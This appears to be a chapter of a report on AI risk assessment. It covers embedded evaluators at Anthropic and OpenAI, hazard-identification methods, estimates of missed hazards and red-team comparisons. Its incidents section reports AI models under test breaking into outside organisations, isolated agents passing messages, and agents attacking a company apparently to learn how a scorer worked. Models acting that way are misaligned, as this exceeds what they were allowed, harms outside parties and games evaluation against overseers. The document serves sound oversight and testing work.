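On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to placing outside evaluators inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". By mid-November both companies had announced agreements, but on different terms:

| Evaluator and company | People and time | Access | Publication |
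|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not announced | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve it. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. |
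| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | Transluce controls the text, apart from redactions, but can't publish results on internal-only models. |

OpenAI also has agreements with METR and with Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work.

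METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to the September pledge, but OpenAI's arrangements do not. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

The limits on conversations with employees may matter most. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a serious discussion. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces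 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, republished by the NPR member station Boise State Public Radio). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones is harsher, but its owner also has a conflict of interest because it has sued OpenAI.

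Anthropic also has a weaker arrangement, in which it will pay the consultancy Accenture for evaluations led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. This appears to break the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer.

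### Closeness and distance

Evaluators who work inside a company can see things that no test of a finished model would reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a bank, unlike an AI company, can't ask its examiners to leave.

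A close relationship with the developer can also make an evaluator less willing to criticise it. The evaluator depends on the developer for access, may come to share its assumptions, and may want to work there. People outside the company have less reason to trust a favourable report from such an evaluator.

METR's record suggests that an evaluator can work closely with a developer and still criticise it. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in another Anthropic report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR accepts no payment for this work, although METR's *Featured Research* says that companies provide access to their models and free use of them. This is only one critical review, so it doesn't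 show how often other evaluators withhold criticism.

A developer can get some of both benefits by having an embedded team investigate and a second team, with no relationship to the company, review the first team's evidence and publish a separate opinion. The second team needs to see the unredacted report, or it can only judge the evidence the developer chose to release. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful but still keeps them within OpenAI.

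### The facilitator of an internal session

The same six questions apply to the facilitator of a hazard identification session, who can influence the result by cutting a discussion short or by wording a log entry mildly. For the office agent, the accountancy firm and the developer could agree on these terms:

| Part | Term |
|---|---|
| Selection | The firm chooses. The developer can object only to a conflict of interest. |
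| Payment | Each company pays half of a fixed fee in advance. The facilitator sells neither of them other services. |
| Scope | The facilitator can add items to the scope sheet. Anyone who removes one gives a written reason. |
| Access and time | The facilitator receives all documents a week before the first meeting and can recall any participant. |
| Publication | The facilitator sends the log, with any objections, directly to the manager who approves the release and to the firm's partners. |
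| Dismissal | Neither company can replace the facilitator alone or punish a participant for raising a hazard. |

Independence is less of a drawback in hazard identification sessions than in testing. The engineer and the accountant supply the knowledge of the system, so the facilitator can be someone with no ties to either company. Scenario writers are kept apart from estimators for a similar reason, since people judge a question more fairly when they have no stake in the answer.

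A small developer that can't afford an outside facilitator could borrow one from another department, whose manager should not be responsible for the product. The log should record the facilitator's relationship to the developer. The hardest task for an internal facilitator will be protecting participants from their own managers, so anonymous written ideas matter more. The facilitator should keep the original wording of each idea in case a manager later asks the scribe to soften it.

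## Checking how much was missed

The office agent's hazard log alone doesn't show how many hazards the team missed. The organiser can estimate the number by giving the same system to a second team or by planting hazards for the team to find. Once the agent is in use, the organiser can also compare the log with real incidents. Researchers in healthcare and the process industries have compared teams' hazard lists with each other and with real incidents, and found large gaps in the lists they studied.

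### Two teams, one process

For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The same facilitators led both, using the same diagram of the service. One group spent two hours on SWIFT and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare and found 72.

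| | SWIFT group's 61 risks | FMEA group's 72 risks |
|---|---|---|
| The other group also found it | 17 | 16 |
| The other group found part of it | 11 | 14 |
| The other group did not find it | 33 | 42 |

(The numbers of matches differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other listed as one.)

The groups also disagreed about serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. The SWIFT group had no full match for any of the 12, and no match at all for seven of them, including recording the wrong dose.

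The workshops differed in people, technique and length, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these caused the disagreement. But lists can differ as much when both teams use the same technique. Two teams from the same English hospital trust each used FMEA to study how staff gave two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 failures, and only 17 were on both lists.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the antibiotic teams' lists with the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common type of incident in the reports and one that neither team had listed. The teams began work in 2009, so someone could have searched the reports beforehand.

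The warfarin workshops missed whole subjects because of their scope. Earlier investigations had found that the worst problems arose when patients moved between services, for example when the clinic had to communicate with family doctors. Both groups largely overlooked these problems because the diagram covered only what the service controlled. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic took blood. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the procedure, and it never reached the final list.

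Under a rule borrowed from STPA, the system includes only the parts an organisation can control. This rule should be applied with caution. Potts and colleagues recommend recording issues that seem out of scope and reviewing them regularly to see whether the scope should change.

Teams also disagree about ratings. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, physicists and therapists gave significantly different detection scores to 44% of the failures. The physicists, who had designed many of the checks, generally thought failures were harder to detect than the therapists did.

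### What HAZOP teams have missed

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, started from incidents. They collected 51 descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a data bank. Evaluators then judged which of the causes HAZOP, FMEA and two other techniques would have identified in a plant-wide analysis. They put the share at 55% overall, but it varied by type of cause:

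| Where the cause lay | Share the techniques would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| Human actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |

These figures are probably too high, because the evaluators knew what had happened. Shebl and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence because they used lists that real teams had written.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board has investigated accidents at plants whose owners had already analysed the hazards. At Chevron's Richmond refinery, the analysts had not identified the type of corrosion involved. At BP's Texas City refinery, the analysts had relied on alarms that did not work and had not considered what could go wrong during startup. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009), which draws on the Board's cases, blames misapplied techniques for leaving hazards "either undetected or unappreciated".

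A hazard in the log can also cause an accident if nobody acts on it. A list of ten common faults from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) includes poor hazard identification, too few participants and failure to follow up on actions. Someone reviewing an incident should find out whether the team never raised the hazard, misjudged it, or recommended an action that nobody took, because a better brainstorming technique would help only in the first case.

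### Comparisons of STPA with other techniques

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students applied STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. They identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer. They found no technique significantly easier to use or understand than the others.

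Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured a technique's effectiveness by the number of different requirements it identified. A higher count doesn't prove that a technique finds a larger share of the serious hazards.

Two researchers later analysed a car's collision avoidance system, one with FMEA and the other with STPA. The FMEA identified 21 hazards and the STPA 22, with 13 in common, so the combined list had 30. This supports the view that STPA finds different hazards rather than simply more of them.

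Teikari, in a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, reported that in some systems STPA had found faults that older techniques had missed. Leveson, who developed STPA, and her colleagues got the same result when they compared it with the standard aviation process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. But the inventor of a method is likely to apply it better than most users would. Leveson (2026) writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that scientific comparisons with traditional tools "are beginning", more than twenty years after she started developing STPA.

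### What carries over to AI

An AI developer who runs a single exercise, even with experienced facilitators, may find less than half of what a second team would list. The exercise is also likely to neglect similar subjects, because an AI agent too has operators, managers and connections to other organisations. The developer can copy the simplest remedy from the antibiotic study by giving the team a summary of past incidents.

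The percentages don't carry over to AI. The pharmacists worked in the service they were analysing, and the hospital had three years of incident reports. A team studying a new AI agent has less experience, and the model may change before the team finishes. Attackers also look for hazards that the team missed, whereas nobody was trying to make the warfarin clinic fail. These differences suggest that AI teams miss more, but nobody has measured whether they do.

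### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then seeing how many in a second catch have marks. A developer can do the same with two teams that study the same system separately:

Estimated total = hazards found by team A × hazards found by team B ÷ hazards found by both

Suppose team A finds 24 hazards in the office agent, team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's hazards. If we assume it also found half of all hazards, the total is 24 × 30 ÷ 12 = 60. Together the teams found 24 + 30 − 12 = 42 distinct hazards, so they missed about 18.

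Potts and colleagues used a version of the formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman that works better for small numbers. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives about 59 in this example. The estimate is rough, with an approximate 95% range from 42, the number already found, to 75.

The calculation assumes that the system doesn't change between the two exercises and that every hazard is equally easy to find. It also assumes that a hazard's being on one list has no effect on whether it is on the other. Shared training or a shared checklist breaks these assumptions, because both teams find the same familiar hazards and miss the same unfamiliar ones. Suppose the office agent really has 100 hazards, and 40 of them are on a checklist that both teams use:

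| | Hazards that exist | Found by each team | Found by both, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the checklist | 40 | 24 (60%) | 14.4 |
| Not on the checklist | 60 | 6 (10%) | 0.6 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 15 |

The estimated total is 30 × 30 ÷ 15 = 60. The teams have found 45 hazards, so the organiser would expect 15 more when 55 remain. Separate estimates for the two rows would give the correct totals of 40 and 60, but only with these average figures. In practice, the number of hazards outside the checklist that both teams found would be zero, one or two, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

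If the teams divide the subject between them, or use techniques that find different kinds of hazards, they will find fewer of the same hazards and the estimate will instead be too high.

For the warfarin service, Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated a total of 190 risks, of which the two groups had found about 110. The estimate depends heavily on the matching. The same formula gives roughly 260 if only full matches count and roughly 150 if every partial match counts as a full one. Two of the researchers first matched the lists independently and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

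Even 260 could be too low, because both groups worked from a diagram that left out hygiene and most contact with other services. Capture–recapture can't count hazards that neither group had any chance of finding.

For the office agent, the second team should have a different facilitator and no members from the first. It should get the same facts about the system but draw its own diagram and use a different technique. Two people should then independently match the two teams' lists of hazards before comparing their decisions. If a full second exercise costs too much, the organiser could choose three of the agent's eight functions at random and have the second team study only those. The organiser should also compare the most serious hazards separately, since a good overall match could come mostly from minor ones.

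### Planted hazards

Another check is to hide some known hazards and count how many the team finds. Software testers call this error seeding. Someone outside the team plants the hazards and keeps a sealed list of them. For a hazard identification session, that person could alter the system diagram to show the backups on the same drive as the original files. For the red team, they could set the monitor in the test copy to ignore attachments above a certain size.

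Suppose someone plants ten hazards, and the team finds seven of them along with 35 real ones. If the planted hazards are as hard to find as the real ones, the team found about 70% of the real hazards. That implies about 50 real hazards in total (35 ÷ 0.7), of which about 15 remain unfound. With only ten planted hazards, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%, which puts the total number of real hazards between about 38 and 100.

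Planted hazards are often easier to find than real ones because someone has to think of them first. Whoever plants them can reduce this problem by adapting faults from incidents in other organisations. Blind auditing exercises also plant flaws, but on a larger scale, with researchers training them into a model.

The team should know that there may be planted hazards, or it could feel deceived when it learns of them. This knowledge may make the team search harder than usual, so the measured detection rate could be too high. After the count, the planter has to undo every change and remove the planted entries from the log. A second person should check this before the pilot starts.

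A reviewer who has only the finished log can still judge its quality. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) proposes measuring how completely a team identified the safeguards for its hazards. This measure could expose careless work, but a team could list every safeguard for the 40 hazards it found and still have missed another 40 hazards.

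### Comparing red teams

Red-team exercises are hard to compare because they have little in common. Feffer and Sinha examined six of them, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Some developers ran one round, while others used early results to plan further rounds. Some tested for specific risks to national security, and others looked for anything "harmful". The organisers of only three exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they found, and only one released its full set of attacks.

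Even with a broad goal, some testers who had limited time kept returning to kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so harms that were harder to produce may have gone untested. Short hazard identification sessions may have a similar problem. In *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, groups with little time for discussion mostly recorded common failures.

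Feffer and Sinha list questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including how they will judge success, what blind spots the team may have and whether someone else could reproduce the work. Most of the exercises Feffer and Sinha studied date from 2022 and 2023. Developers have published more since then, but still rarely enough for readers to compare two exercises.

CSET warns that red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none, yet people often treat it as an assurance of safety. A test that finds nothing applies only to the version tested and the conditions of the test. The result also depends on what harms the organiser expected, because those expectations determine who is on the team and what they try. CSET wants measures for comparing how well different systems have been red teamed.

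One measure it suggests is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Testers could measure how much they have to alter a prompt to get past the safeguards on each version of a model. This would show whether a known attack had become harder, but a completely different attack might still be easy.

The best evidence would come from two independent red teams that tested the same version of a model for the same number of hours and then matched their findings. No such study of a frontier model appears to be public. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models and published the results, but each company used its own tests. If only one company reported a problem, readers can't tell whether the other missed it or never looked for it.

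Sheshadri and colleagues found that the same tool could help an AI agent find one hidden behaviour and hinder it in finding another. This suggests that different red teams would also find different faults, although the study used a single agent rather than separate groups of people.

The office agent's developer could run a small version of the missing study by splitting its six red teamers into two groups of three for the first two days. Each group would work on its own copy of the agent and keep its own record. The developer should count kinds of failure rather than successful attacks, since 50 leaks from one invoice show only one fault. If the groups have few findings in common, the developer should extend the testing, even if both found only minor faults.

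### The incidents of 2026 and the earlier lists

The 2026 incidents, in which AI models under test attacked outside organisations, allow a comparison like the one in the antibiotic study. The table compares them with four documents that developers could have read beforehand: the EU's Code of Practice, Mylius's STPA study, the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide and the test scenarios in Petri 2.0. The last column is a judgement based on public accounts, and the companies may have done tests they didn't publish.

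| What happened | In the earlier documents? | Tested beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Models broke into real organisations. | Yes. The Code names offensive cyber operations and loss of control. | Partly. Developers were measuring hacking ability when the break-ins happened. |
| Agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages. | Partly. Mylius describes information surviving in a shared file, and Petri 2.0 has scenarios about collusion between agents. | Apparently not well enough in the environment where it happened. |
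| Misconfigured tests reached outside organisations. | Yes. The Japanese guide tells testers to consider other organisations that a test could affect. | Apparently not well enough, because Anthropic disclosed the break-ins about three months after the earliest one. |
| Hundreds of agents joined an attack on another company, apparently to learn how a scorer worked. | No, not as a specific scenario. Researchers had long known that AI systems exploit the way people score them. | No published test appears to have covered it. |

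A wider search might find the last scenario in another document. On this evidence, most of the harms were already known in general terms, and the larger failure was that nobody had developed a specific, working check for them, such as trying to pass a file between two isolated runs.

The incidents also reveal a gap in scope, because the harm began during testing, which developers usually think of as a way to find hazards. The office agent's scope sheet has the same gap as the warfarin diagram, because its period starts on the first day of the pilot. A team that followed it strictly would never ask what the agent could do to outsiders during red teaming. The organiser should extend the period to include development and testing.

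### The problem of hindsight

In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who knew the outcome judged it more likely than those who didn't. Someone who reads an old hazard list after an incident can make the same mistake and see a clear warning in a vague entry. An entry such as "loss of control" would match almost any incident in which an AI agent did something unwanted.

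A reviewer can guard against this by asking what a reader would have done about the entry before the incident. An engineer could do little with "agents may collude" but would know what to test after reading "agents in separate runs may write to the same package cache". Only the second entry should count as having anticipated such an exchange of messages.

The reviewer should also count the entries that matched no incident. A list with thousands of vague entries would cover nearly everything that happened, but no team could have acted on all of them. An unmatched entry isn't necessarily a mistake, since a safeguard may have prevented the harm or the event may be rare.

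Public incidents are also a biased sample. People outside the company noticed the attack on Hugging Face, but an agent that quietly corrupts its owner's records may never appear in the news. A hazard list could therefore cover most known incidents and still miss the harms that are hardest to detect.

For the office agent, the scribe should save a dated copy of the log on the day the pilot starts, so that nobody can improve the old entries later. When incidents occur, the organiser can mix short descriptions of them with descriptions of invented incidents, some far-fetched. Two people who don't know which incidents were real then decide whether the saved log covers each one, accepting a match only if the entry has the same function and cause. If they also find matches for the far-fetched incidents, the entries are probably too broad to be useful.
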